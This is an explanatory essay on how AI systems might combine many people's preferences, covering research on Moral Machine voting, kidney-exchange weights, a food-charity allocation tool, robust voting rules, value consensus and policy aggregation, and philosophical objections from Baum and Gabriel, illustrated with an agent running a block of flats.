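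Dong and colleagues tested the rules on several datasets, including the Moral Machine. They fitted one Bradley-Terry model with 24 features to each country's answers and treated the 137 countries as voters. They left out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete answers and those whose model predicted fewer than half of the answers used to fit it. For each of 60 simulated elections, they generated 100 policies, each with 24 random weights. To calculate a country's utility for a policy, they multiplied each of the country's weights by the policy's weight for the same feature and added the results.

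The data didn't show which policies each country would accept, so the researchers simulated that too. In half the elections, each country accepted the 20, 30 or 40 per cent of policies with the highest utility. In the rest, each country accepted any policy that matched its views on more than half of the dilemmas about which it had a strong opinion.

In every election, there was at least one policy that all 137 countries accepted, and the two-stage rule permitted only such policies. Without the second stage, the rule also permitted an average of 26 policies per election that at least one country rejected, and the least popular of these typically had the support of 61 per cent of countries. In all 60 elections, a simpler veto, which divides the size of the group by the total number of voters, permitted at least one policy that most countries rejected. The least popular policy it permitted typically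 had 28 per cent support.

The minority veto made little difference here. Across all 60 elections, permitting every policy that most countries accepted would have let through only 83 more policies than the veto rule did, or between one and two per election. The veto mattered more in tests based on Keswani and colleagues' kidney data, where the voters were 301 individual people. In 37 of 60 elections there, majority approval permitted at least one option that a minority could have blocked even under the simpler veto. This never happened with the Moral Machine data.

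The way the researchers simulated acceptance may explain part of this difference, but another likely reason is that each country voted as a single unit. Suppose the 30 per cent who care only about legality make up the same share of every country's population. Every country's model would then lean towards the other 70 per cent, so all 137 countries would agree and none would veto a policy on the minority's behalf.

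## Does the method work better with a few people who know the task?

In the Moral Machine, strangers answered questions about accidents that hardly any of them will ever face. A hospital or charity can instead ask people who know something about a single decision it makes every day. Researchers have tried this with kidney transplants, hospital beds and donated food, but only the food project relied on people who did the work themselves.

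### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative willing to donate one, but their body would reject it. In a kidney exchange, these pairs swap donors. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others, and either way two patients get a kidney and one doesn't. Most exchanges assign weights to possible transplants, and a committee often sets these weights ad hoc.

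Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to get the weights from the public. They first asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers which facts about a patient should count. Eighty named age, which the instructions had used as an example, 53 named behaviour that affects health, and 44 named general health. The next most common answer, having dependants, came up only 18 times, so the researchers kept the first three.

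Each patient was described by age, drinking and health, with two possible descriptions for each. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. This gives eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 workers judged all 28 pairs, taking seven minutes on average. They chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94 per cent of the comparisons involving that type, and the old, heavy drinker with skin cancer in 6 per cent of the comparisons involving that type.

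The researchers then fitted a single Bradley-Terry model to all 8,092 answers, with no separate voter models. Since everyone judged every pair, the model ranks the eight types exactly as a Borda count would.

The exchange's software uses the resulting weights only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney. It then picks the matching with the highest total weight among those that reach this number.

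In simulations of five years of matching, the software matched about 62 per cent of patients whether or not it used the weights. All eight types of patient did about equally well without the weights, but with them the most popular type was matched nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has blood type AB.

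Tie-breaking therefore protected the overall number of matches, but it made a large difference to some patients. The workers could not have foreseen this, because they had chosen who should get a single kidney from a waiting list, and nobody had told them their answers would matter mainly to people with an unlucky blood type.

### Why a 90 per cent preference isn't nine times the value

The weights come from a version of the Bradley-Terry model that expresses chances as ratios. If people choose patient A over patient B 90 per cent of the time, A's weight is nine times B's. But people can choose reliably even when their preference is weak. For example, 99 per cent of people might choose a patient who would gain 21 years of life over one who would gain 20, and the weights would then be 99 to 1 for a difference of one year.

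In the kidney study, the most popular type of patient has a weight of 1 and the next has 0.24. The weights of all seven less popular types, including that one, add up to 0.48. Software that maximised total weight would therefore save one young, healthy, light drinker rather than seven patients, one of each other type. Freedman and colleagues considered it inappropriate to use the weights for such choices, because the workers had never compared one patient with several. These choices don't arise when the weights are used only to break ties, because every matching considered then includes the same number of patients.

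The size of the weights can still matter in a tie. Suppose one matching saves one patient of the most popular type and one of the least popular type, while another saves two patients of the second most popular type. With the fitted weights, the first matching has the higher total, 1.00 to 0.47. The researchers also tried weights that kept the same order but fell in tiny equal steps from 1 to 0.993. With those, the second matching has the higher total, 1.998 to 1.993. But in the simulations, switching to the equal steps hardly changed how often each type got a match.

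Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They would want more than two patient ages, expert advice on matters such as the outlook after skin cancer, and input from patients, donors and hospital staff. But they say medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for deciding how much weight to give to whether a patient has small children. People who know a task well may know the facts, have a stake in the outcome or have thought about the trade-offs, but not necessarily all three.

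### Twenty-three people and a food charity

For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. When a shop or caterer has food about to expire, a dispatcher at the charity chooses an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On busy days, each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient or came to mind, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves driving, but many donors are in wealthier areas.

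The 23 participants were all three members of staff who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. The people who eat the food did not take part. Most of them knew nothing about how it reached them, and the charity had no contact details for them, so the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent their interests.

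Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The descriptions included travel time, local poverty and income, access to food, the organisation's size and when it last received a donation. Participants who continued then wrote their own scoring rules, giving points for each factor, and tested them on a few examples. Thirteen people also answered another 50 to 100 questions so the researchers could refit their models.

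Fifteen participants completed every session. Each compared their fitted model with their own scoring rules, without knowing which was which, and looked at the cases where the two disagreed. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules. For the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models correctly predicted 83 per cent of 50 new answers on average, compared with 78 per cent for the rules. One volunteer's fitted model was right only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for her own rules, so she would have been badly represented if the researchers had offered her only the fitted model.

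The sessions also changed what people wanted. One volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't count. A staff member gave more weight to travel time when she compared organisations, but more to poverty and income when she wrote rules. She chose the model fitted to her comparisons because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice. It may not have been the better account of her values, but she could see the conflict and settle it herself.

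For each donation, all 23 models rank the available organisations and a Borda count combines the rankings. Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Each member of staff has about five times as many votes as each person from a recipient organisation. The participants' reason was that the staff knew the whole operation. This is a good reason to trust the staff on logistics, but a weaker one for letting them decide how to weigh an extra mile of driving against a neighbourhood's poverty.

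The software shows the dispatcher the 12 highest-ranked organisations and explains why each did well. The dispatcher makes the final choice.

### What changed in the deliveries and in people's trust

Lee and colleagues ran the models on 1,760 donations that the charity delivered in 2018 and compared the results with the dispatchers' choices.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
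| Most donations to any one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The more even distribution is weak evidence for voting, because choosing organisations at random spread the donations even more evenly. It is more impressive that the models sent food to poorer areas while also shortening the journeys. But the researchers didn't test a simple formula written by the staff alone, which might have done just as well, since every group's average model put distance among its top three factors and favoured organisations in greater need. Old records also can't show whether the organisations would have accepted the food or volunteers would have agreed to drive it.

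In interviews, participants said that involving several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. Eight also viewed the charity more sympathetically, some because they had found the decisions hard to make. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave less weight than she did to poverty and access to food. One donor considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, a reason that wouldn't apply to the hundreds of organisations that never met them.

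Lee and colleagues think participants have little to gain by lying, since each model votes on many donations that nobody can predict. This seems too optimistic about the recipient organisations. The manager of a large food pantry can know that her pantry would benefit if size counted for more, even if she can't predict any particular donation. But she couldn't change much alone with 3 per cent of the votes.

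### Which voting rules withstand wrong predictions?

The driverless-car system averages its models, so it doesn't have to choose a voting rule. The food system has only 23 models and can spend five seconds on each donation, so it keeps them separate and needs a rule. Some of the models' predictions will be wrong, so Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, asked which rules would still give the same result as people's true rankings.

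They assume that each person has a true ranking and that her model's errors follow a pattern called the Mallows model. The probability that her model predicts a given ranking is proportional to φⁿ, where n is the number of pairs that ranking puts in the wrong order and φ is between 0 and 1. A larger φ means more errors. With three food pantries and a φ of 0.3, the model correctly orders two pantries that are adjacent in her true ranking 77 per cent of the time, and correctly orders her first and last choices relative to each other 89 per cent of the time.

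Kahng and colleagues prove that these errors can produce the wrong winner under any rule, such as Copeland or ranked pairs, that follows pairwise majorities whenever those majorities form a clear ranking. Suppose 55 per cent of many voters rank the pantries A, B, C and 45 per cent rank them B, C, A, so a majority prefers A to B. In the larger group, A and B are neighbours, so the models often swap them, and A loses 12.7 percentage points of its support. In the smaller group, A and B are at opposite ends of the ranking, so swaps are rarer and A gains only 5.2 points. B therefore beats A by 52.5 to 47.5 per cent in the predicted rankings. Copeland and ranked pairs would pick A from the true rankings but B from the predicted ones, and adding more voters would make this mistake more certain.

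Borda picks B in both cases because B's average score, which falls from 1.45 to 1.29, stays above A's, which falls from 1.10 to 1.07. More generally, if two options' true average scores are far enough apart, the chance that Borda ranks them in the wrong order shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, Borda made no mistakes when φ was 0.3 or less. At higher values of φ, mistakes quickly became rarer as the gap between two options' scores grew.

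In *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, Heilman (2022) considers fair voting rules that limit each voter's influence and never elect an option that loses every pairwise contest. He conjectures that Borda is the most stable of these rules when votes change at random. He derives this only for three candidates, and only when the changed votes are almost unrelated to the originals.

But a stable result isn't necessarily a good one. Always sending food to the same pantry would be stable. Someone who thinks A should win because most people prefer it will conclude that Borda gets the example wrong both times. The theorem is a reason to use Borda if people already find its results acceptable, as the food project's participants did.

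The guarantee also requires many voters whose models make independent errors. In the food system, the three staff hold almost half the votes, so independent errors of similar size would average out only about as well as among 12 equal voters. One staff member pointed out that a computer would never know that somebody at one organisation loves peaches and bakes peach pies. If no model includes a fact like this, no voting rule can make up for the omission, which is a good reason to leave the final choice to a dispatcher.

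### Ten well-chosen questions about hospital beds

Few organisations can ask everyone as many questions as the food project did. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested whether choosing the questions carefully helps. The 193 participants compared policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients get a critical care bed. The researchers had simulated 25 policies with British data from 2020, and participants saw how many years of life each would save and how patients of different ages would fare.

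The software keeps track of every set of weights that fits a person's answers, allowing for some inconsistency. It then asks the question that would lead to the best policy recommendation in the worst case, across all the person's possible answers and all the remaining sets of weights. Each participant answered ten questions chosen this way and ten chosen at random, then compared the two resulting policies. Of the 155 people with a preference, 94 preferred the policy based on the software's chosen questions and 61 preferred the one based on random questions.

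This gain is useful and takes no extra effort, but it doesn't produce a decision for a hospital, which needs one policy for all its patients. Of the 193 participants, 128 gave a series of answers to the well-chosen questions that nobody else gave. Johnston and colleagues recommended a policy to each person separately and didn't combine the recommendations.

### Does knowing the task help?

| System | People asked | Questions per person | Knowledge of the task | Rule | Use in practice |
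|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney exchange | 289, plus 100 who suggested what should count | 28 | None required | One pooled model, used to break ties | Simulation only |
| Food donations | 23 | 40 to 50 at first, up to about 200 in all | Staff, drivers, donors and recipient organisations | Borda count with weighted votes | Built into the charity's software, but tested only on past donations |
| Critical care beds | 193 | 21 | 49% said they worked in healthcare | None | Online experiment only |

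The food project has the strongest evidence that its models represented the people behind them. But none of the three teams compared knowledgeable people with others on the same task, so knowledge may not be the reason for this result. The food project's participants also had four sessions in which to think, and could reject a model that misrepresented them. A designer could offer the same to people who know little about a task, but the sessions took at least four hours per person. For the nine residents of the block of flats, that would be at least 36 hours in total for one kind of decision, and they would have to start again for the next.

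It is also unclear how any of these systems would perform in daily use. Lee and colleagues described a field trial as their next step, while Kahng and colleagues wrote in the same year that they were already using Borda in the charity's "implemented" system. Neither paper reports results from live donations. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) continued the kidney work, again with a simulated exchange. No results are known from live use of any of the three systems in 2025 or 2026, although a trial could have gone unreported.

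*The Right to AI* (2025) still cites the food project as evidence that participation can bring an algorithm's results closer to local values. It also warns that people may tire of repeated consultation if it produces no results.

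## Should the agent combine people's values, their choices or whole plans of action?

Suppose a courier rings at the block of flats at six every morning. Five of the nine residents give hospitality a weight of 0.6 and security a weight of 0.4. The other four give hospitality 0.1 and security 0.9. Everyone agrees that opening the door serves only hospitality and keeping it shut serves only security. If the residents vote, the agent opens the door, by five votes to four. If the agent averages their weights instead, security leads by 0.62 to 0.38 and the agent keeps the door shut.

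Either way, one side gets what it wants every morning of the year. The agent could instead choose a plan for the whole year, such as opening the door on some mornings and not on others.

Combining people's values can even lead to a decision that everyone opposes if they interpret those values differently. Suppose the burgled resident gives security a weight of 0.9 and hospitality 0.1. She thinks opening the door is slightly safer than leaving a stranger outside (+1 for security) but very inconsiderate to sleeping guests (−5 for hospitality). Her total is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so she wants the door open. The piano teacher has the same weights and ratings but swapped between the two values, so her total is also 0.4. Their average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and their average ratings are −2 and −2. An agent that multiplies each average weight by the matching average rating and adds the results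 gets −2, so it keeps the door shut. Each woman cares little about the value that she thinks opening the door would harm, and averaging weights and ratings separately loses that connection. The agent could avoid the mistake by averaging their totals.

### One consensus on values

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the single value system that is closest to everyone's. For each value, the method finds the consensus weight that minimises

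Σ |consensus weight − person's weight|ᵖ

where the sum covers all the people and the designer chooses p. A larger p makes large distances count for more. Suppose five residents rate the importance of security as 1, 1, 1, 2 and 9. With p = 1, the consensus is the median, 1. With p = 2, it is the average, 2.8. As p approaches infinity, only the largest distance matters, so the consensus is 5, halfway between the lowest and highest ratings.

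The researchers call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises the total distance between people's values and the consensus. They call p = ∞ egalitarian, because it makes the worst-served person as well served as possible. Setting p between 1 and ∞ gives a compromise between the two. The utilitarian consensus here would be the same if the resident who answered 9 had answered 2.

The egalitarian consensus gives her rating substantial weight, but it also lets her control the result. If her true rating is 5 and she reports it honestly, the egalitarian consensus is 3. If she claims 9 instead, it rises to 5, the result she wants. The same lie moves the average from 2 to 2.8 and leaves the median at 1. A voter model's wrong estimate could have the same effect, so p = ∞ is a risky choice when data are scarce.

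*Aggregating Value Systems for Decision Support* (Lera Leri, 2024) applies the method to answers from the European Values Study, a survey of values across Europe, and to a public consultation that recorded people's choices. Different values of p produced different consensuses. In the courier example, the agent opens the door with p = 1, because the median weight on hospitality is 0.6, but keeps it shut with p = 2 or p = ∞. The tests can't show which p is right, because how much an outlier should count is a moral question.

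### Several value systems, with a policy for each

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues let people form groups, each with its own consensus. Each person says how far she is willing to move from her own value system. The software links people whose value systems are close enough, then repeatedly moves each person's position towards her neighbours' while pulling it back towards her own. It cuts a link when an agreement would take someone past her limit. Moving a weight from its original value w costs a person

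((new weight − w) / (1 − w))²

so people resist changes to the values they care about most. A shift of 0.1 costs four times as much from a weight of 0.6 as from 0.2.

In data from the European Values Study and a public consultation, the groups' value systems were much closer to their members' own than a single consensus was. Some improvement is almost guaranteed, since people who can choose among several agreements will usually find a closer one. Closeness also doesn't show whether people would be happier with the resulting decisions.

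In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) go further and train a policy for each group. In their method, people compare whole sequences of actions. In the flats, a resident might see records of two days and say which she prefers overall, which was more secure and which was more hospitable.

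The software uses the answers to learn scores for how well each action serves each value in each situation, and assumes that people more or less agree on these scores. It also learns several sets of weights for the values. It assigns each person to the set that best predicts her overall preferences, refits the scores and weights, and repeats. While it trains a policy for each group, it asks people about new sequences that those policies produce, because scores that fit the old sequences may be wrong about behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

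The researchers tested this on simulated people in two simple environments. In one, firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives whatever the consequences. The method sorted 15 people with five different value systems into four or five groups, and the groups' value systems correctly predicted 97 per cent of comparisons the researchers had held back. In the other, driving a car involved trade-offs between reaching the destination, safety and comfort. The method sorted 28 people with 14 value systems into four to six groups and predicted 91 per cent of comparisons. Without the follow-up questions, accuracy fell to 92 and 77 per cent, and the trained policies performed badly.

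These are good results, but each simulated person in the firefighting test gave 300 answers before the follow-up questions began. Real residents would also change their minds. The groups still share a front door, so the agent needs a way to choose between their policies.

The agent may not always have to choose. Two groups with different preferences sometimes ended up with the same policy. The researchers list this as a limitation because the extra group adds nothing to the set of policies. It would be welcome in the flats, where residents could live with the same policy without resolving their disagreement about values.

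### Ranking a plan against all other plans

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) combines people's preferences over whole policies. It starts with each person's reward function, which scores every action in every situation and which an agent can try to estimate from that person's behaviour. The obvious next step would be to add up everyone's reward functions and train one policy on the total.

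But behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of the rewards. If all the night nurse's rewards were ten times as large, her best policy would be the same, so she would behave the same way. The agent can't tell from her behaviour which set of numbers to use, but the larger set would give her ten times the influence on the total.

Rankings avoid this problem, because multiplying all of someone's rewards by ten doesn't change which policies she prefers. But there are too many policies to list, so Alamdari and colleagues describe a policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each situation. All the possible combinations of these frequencies form a geometric shape. A policy's rank for one person is the share of the shape's volume that contains policies she likes less. The agent can estimate this share by generating many random policies and counting how many of them she likes less.

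With the courier, a plan is just the share of mornings on which the door opens. For a resident who wants it open, opening on 70 per cent of mornings beats 70 per cent of all plans. For one who wants it shut, the same plan beats 30 per cent. Different rules then use these ranks in different ways:

- The Borda count adds up everyone's ranks. The five residents outweigh the four, so the door always opens.
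- The max-quantile rule makes the lowest rank as high as possible. The door opens on half of all mornings, which gives everyone a plan that beats half the alternatives.
- The proportional veto lets any share of the residents rule out the same share of plans. The four can rule out every plan that opens the door on more than five ninths of mornings, and the five can rule out every plan that opens it on fewer. Only five ninths is left.

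| What the agent combines | Rule | Mornings on which the door opens |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Average weights (p = 2) | None |
| Values | Median weights (p = 1) | All |
| Choices | Majority vote each morning | All |
| Whole plans | Borda count | All |
| Whole plans | Max-quantile | Half |
| Whole plans | Proportional veto | Five in nine |

Working with whole plans makes it possible to share the mornings, but the agent still needs a rule that does so.

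### What this guarantees, and what it assumes

Alamdari and colleagues prove that, for any number of people, there is always a policy that beats at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of all policies for every person. The policy at the shape's centre of mass does this, because any flat cut through the centre leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. That policy ignores what people want, so the max-quantile rule searches for a better one.

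Sometimes the agent can't do much better. Suppose each of the nine flats has a noisy pump beside it, and the agent must always run one of the pumps. Each resident wants the nearest pump to run as little as possible. At least one pump has to run a ninth of the time or more, and only (8/9)⁸ = 39 per cent of policies run that pump more than a ninth of the time, so no policy can beat more than 39 per cent of the others for every resident. The published proof instead has each person want a different action, as if all nine residents were competing for the common room. Equal turns would then beat 61 per cent of policies for everyone, so that example, unlike the one with the pumps, doesn't reach the limit.

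The researchers compared the rules in a simulation of five warehouses, where an agent could inspect one at a time to prevent accidents. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. When each of five people cared about a different warehouse, the index was 0.44 for the policy with the highest total reward, 0.29 for maximin, and about 0.02 for both Borda and max-quantile. With ten people who cared about random sets of warehouses, max-quantile had the lowest index, at 0.06 compared with 0.10 for Borda, but Borda did slightly better on the Nash product.

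The test favours rules that ignore the scale of people's rewards, because the researchers assigned the scales at random and then put everyone on the same scale to measure the results. But if someone's rewards were larger because an accident would be worse for her, giving her more protection might be fair.

The share of policies that a plan beats also depends on how the designer lists the agent's actions, which is another case of the near-copies problem. Suppose the software can open the door by buzzer or by remote lock, and the designer lists these as separate actions. A larger share of the possible policies then open the door often, so a plan has to open it more often to beat half of them. The max-quantile rule now opens the door on 71 per cent of mornings instead of 50, although nobody's preferences have changed.

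Adding up rewards over time is also a problem because it implies that a door that opens on half the mornings provides half the security, when a burglar needs only one open morning. The agent could include recent events in its description of the situation, but that would give it a larger problem to solve. Alamdari and colleagues' simulation had 243 situations and six actions, and they think that going beyond thousands of people, situations or actions will require better algorithms.

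Lying may be harder than in an ordinary vote if the agent learns from behaviour, because a resident who wants to exaggerate how much she likes the cold has to sit in a cold flat. But the researchers only conjecture that some manipulation is unavoidable, and they haven't tested how hard it would be.

### Learning the welfare measure from past decisions

A designer who is willing to compare people's utilities still has to choose between the sum, the Nash product and maximin. All three belong to a family called power means:

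(average of utilityᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, which ranks options in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0, the ranking becomes like that of the Nash product, and as p approaches −∞, it becomes like that of maximin. Lera-Leri and colleagues' method uses a different p, which applies to distances between people's values and is egalitarian at +∞.

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer p from someone's past decisions. Suppose a caretaker used to run the building and once chose a plan that gave two residents utilities of 4 each over one that gave them 9 and 1. The two plans score the same when p is 0.5, so his choice suggests that his p is below 0.5. Another time, he chose utilities of 4 and 1 over 1.6 each, which suggests that his p is above −1. More decisions would narrow the range.

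If everyone counts equally, doubling the number of people adds only a fixed amount to the upper limit on how many decisions the method needs. If the method must also learn how much weight the decision-maker gives each person, doubling the number of people more than doubles that limit. The method needs up to 2.8 times as many decisions if a random 20 per cent of the recorded ones are wrong.

The researchers tested the method with utilities from the models of 18 participants in the food charity project. They chose a p and a set of weights, generated decisions from them instead of using the charity's actual decisions, and checked whether the method could recover p and the weights. Its estimates improved with more data and less noise. When the true p was negative, the estimates of p varied more, perhaps because changes in p then make less difference to the decisions.

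The method also requires data on how each decision affected everyone's utility, and those utilities must be comparable between people. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) tabulates which rules each kind of comparison allows, among rules that meet conditions like Arrow's and treat everyone alike. We can use the sum if we can compare only people's gains and losses, and the lowest or highest utility if we can compare only who is better off. The whole family of power means is available only if ratios between people's utilities are meaningful as well, which pairwise comparisons from nine residents would not establish.

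Even with perfect data, a method that learns from past decisions copies their faults. If it is based on the assumption that the food charity's dispatchers were maximising welfare, its results might suggest that they cared less about the organisations they had forgotten. Such results could help a charity see its own habits but are a poor reason to automate them, so the method seems safer for explaining decisions than for making them.

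### Offering a few policies to choose from

In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) produce a short list of policies, called a portfolio, without fixing p. Whatever p someone prefers between −∞ and 1, at least one policy on the list must achieve a set share, such as 90 per cent, of the best possible welfare for that p.

The algorithm starts near the maximin end and finds the best policy there. It then looks for a higher p up to which this policy still meets the target, finds the best policy for that new p, and repeats until it reaches 1. It doesn't have to check every p in between, because a policy's power mean never falls as p rises. If a policy's score at the lower p is at least 90 per cent of the best possible score at the higher p, the policy meets the target for every p between them.

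One test used data from ARMMAN, a charity in India that sends health information to mothers by automated phone message. Health workers can also call a limited number of the mothers each week, and a policy decides whom to call. A single policy from a fixed set of trained policies achieved at least 92 per cent of the best available welfare for every p the researchers checked, while a randomly chosen one achieved 48 per cent at its worst p. In a simulation of aid after a natural disaster, a single policy achieved only 71 per cent, a set of two achieved 90 per cent and a set of four achieved almost 100 per cent.

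This is a practical way to find out whether an argument about fairness matters. In the phone programme, staff who favoured the sum and staff who favoured maximin could have accepted the same policy and lost little by either standard, but after the disaster they would have had a real choice to make. The portfolio covers only disagreement about p. It can't correct wrong estimates of what people want, and in the flats the landlord would pick from the list unless the residents had agreed on someone else.

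### Data and minorities over many decisions

If the agent has many different decisions to make, combining values needs the fewest answers from each person, because one survey could supply the weights for every decision. Where people agree about how well each option serves each value, the agent can learn this from anyone willing to answer. However, one wrong weight can affect every decision that depends on it.

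Averaging the weights led to the decision the minority wanted about the courier, but it doesn't reliably protect minorities. Each resident's weights add up to 1, so a resident's weight of 0.9 on security shows only that she cares more about security than about hospitality. She may still care less about the door than a neighbour whose weights are 0.4 and 0.6.

Voting on each action needs only nine answers for a single decision. If the agent makes ten decisions every evening, it needs almost 33,000 answers a year and would have to get most of them from voter models. Majority voting is also the worst of these methods for a lasting minority, because that minority loses every vote.

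Combining whole plans by proportional veto protects a minority best, but in general the agent has to know what each resident wants in every situation. It needs much less for a single repeated yes-or-no decision. To open the door on five mornings in nine, it only has to know which side each of the nine residents is on, not how strongly they feel or how one person's utility compares with another's. The agent might therefore use general values for small decisions, and split the few repeated decisions that residents disagree about in proportion to the number on each side.

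The agent could improve on equal shares by asking residents for a few more answers. Suppose the same five residents want a warm common room every evening and the same four want it cool. The five give the heating a weight of 0.9 and the door 0.1, and the four do the reverse. If the agent divides both the mornings and the evenings five to four between the groups, the five residents get 56 per cent of what they want and the four get 44 per cent. If it keeps the door shut every morning and heats the room every evening, everyone gets 90 per cent of what they want. To find this plan, the agent also has to ask each resident whether the door or the heating matters more to them.

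## Should collected preferences settle what an agent does?

Suppose the agent finds a plan that gives all nine residents nearly everything they want, but the plan includes photographing every piano pupil at the door and keeping the pictures permanently. No resident objects, but the pupils and their parents might, and nobody has asked them. An agent can combine preferences perfectly and still do something wrong, so its designer needs a reason to let preferences decide.

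### Why follow the crowd?

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) gives three reasons why a designer might want an AI system to follow society's combined views. Designers may not want to settle moral questions themselves, many people together may judge better than one, and people should have a say in decisions that affect them.

Designers have more reason to leave moral questions to others because there is no proven moral theory to program. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, thinks it very unlikely that any known theory captures the whole truth about morality. Even if someone found the true theory, he argues, evidence and reason alone probably wouldn't persuade everybody else, so building it into a powerful system would impose one group's values on the rest. This is a good argument for seeking a fair procedure, but the procedure needn't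 be a vote. For example, the burgled resident and the piano teacher might both accept a rule that the agent must never lock a resident out, the first for safety and the second for hospitality.

How well a crowd judges depends on how its members' mistakes are related. Suppose each resident has a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly whether the old boiler can safely run through a frost. If they judge independently, a majority of the nine will be right 73 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But more voters can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If there is a one-in-four chance that everyone has believed the same false safety certificate, the majority can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. And if people judge independently but each is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority even more likely to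 be wrong.

A moral judgment is harder to check than the safety of a boiler. Baum points out that the people consulted can't supply the standard for a "better" result, because their approval of their own decisions would prove nothing. A designer who has another standard has already adopted a moral view, and giving everyone a say was supposed to avoid that.

Residents have a claim to influence the agent's decisions because they live with the results, even if the landlord would choose more wisely. This seems the best of the three reasons, but having a claim to be heard doesn't always give someone a right to decide. The piano pupils, for example, should be able to object to the photographs, though few people would give them a vote on the heating.

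### Popular choices can be wrong

Gabriel argues that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people choose or believe, because they could be mistaken. In the past, people accepted many serious injustices. Many moral theories therefore give individuals rights that limit what others may do to them, whatever the total benefit. For example, Gabriel says it could be wrong to scapegoat an innocent person, even if this prevented violence and served society's interest.

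The driverless-car system of Noothigattu and colleagues has no such limit. If its average weights favoured executives over homeless people, the car would too. A government could accept that the weights describe public opinion accurately and still forbid their use in cars.

A defender of voting can reply that whoever writes such a prohibition may also be mistaken. This is a good reason to keep prohibitions few and justify them publicly, but it doesn't show that there should be none. A short list would leave most decisions to the vote. Gabriel notes that rights against being harmed have wide support but don't determine which goals a system should put first.

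### Preferences that people might disown

People's preferences can also be a poor guide to what is good for them or fair to others. Gabriel describes three problems with an AI system that follows the preferences people reveal through their behaviour. People sometimes want things that harm them, perhaps because of addiction or ignorance. They have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. They also adapt to hardship and come to want less than they deserve. In the flats, the student may be content with 15 degrees because he has never lived anywhere warm. One of his neighbours may want the agent to turn away another resident's boyfriend, and a simple vote counts both preferences.

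One remedy is to use the preferences people would have if they were informed and reasoned well. The student might ask for a warmer room if he knew how little it would cost. But Gabriel, following the philosopher David Hume, points out that a fully informed and logical person can still want to hurt someone. The neighbour might know everything about the boyfriend and still want him kept out.

Another remedy is to promote people's interests, such as health, shelter and education. People disagree less about these than about most values, and an agent that respected them would be less likely to harm anyone. But the retired man has an interest in warmth and the student in affording food, so the agent would still need a way to weigh one against the other. Both remedies also give power to whoever decides what counts as informed or what is in someone's interest.

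### Three choices before any vote

Baum mainly objects that society has no single combined view for a designer to follow. Any combined view depends on three prior choices, which he calls standing (whose views count), measurement (how the system learns those views) and aggregation (how it combines them).

Driverless cars illustrate the problem of standing, or whose preferences should count. In one study, energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how the car was programmed to drive. A car that learns from its passengers may learn to drive fast, because they enjoy the shorter journey while the pollution affects everybody. A designer who lets the car learn this way has left everyone else out, perhaps without noticing. Children are another difficult case. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and excluding them could bias a system, since young people tend to hold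 different views on some matters, while future generations cannot vote at all.

How a designer measures preferences matters because people give different answers at different times. In the kidney studies, a designer could count each person's first answer or the answer they gave most often. How the designer combines preferences also matters, even when everyone's answers are clear. In the example of the courier at six in the morning, the agent opened the door under a majority vote but kept it shut when it averaged the residents' values.

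A vote can't make all these choices, because someone must first decide who takes part in it and how it works. Baum's example is that women in the United States and other countries first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. He argues that designers can't leave the three choices to the AI system either, because the way they set it up would determine its answer.

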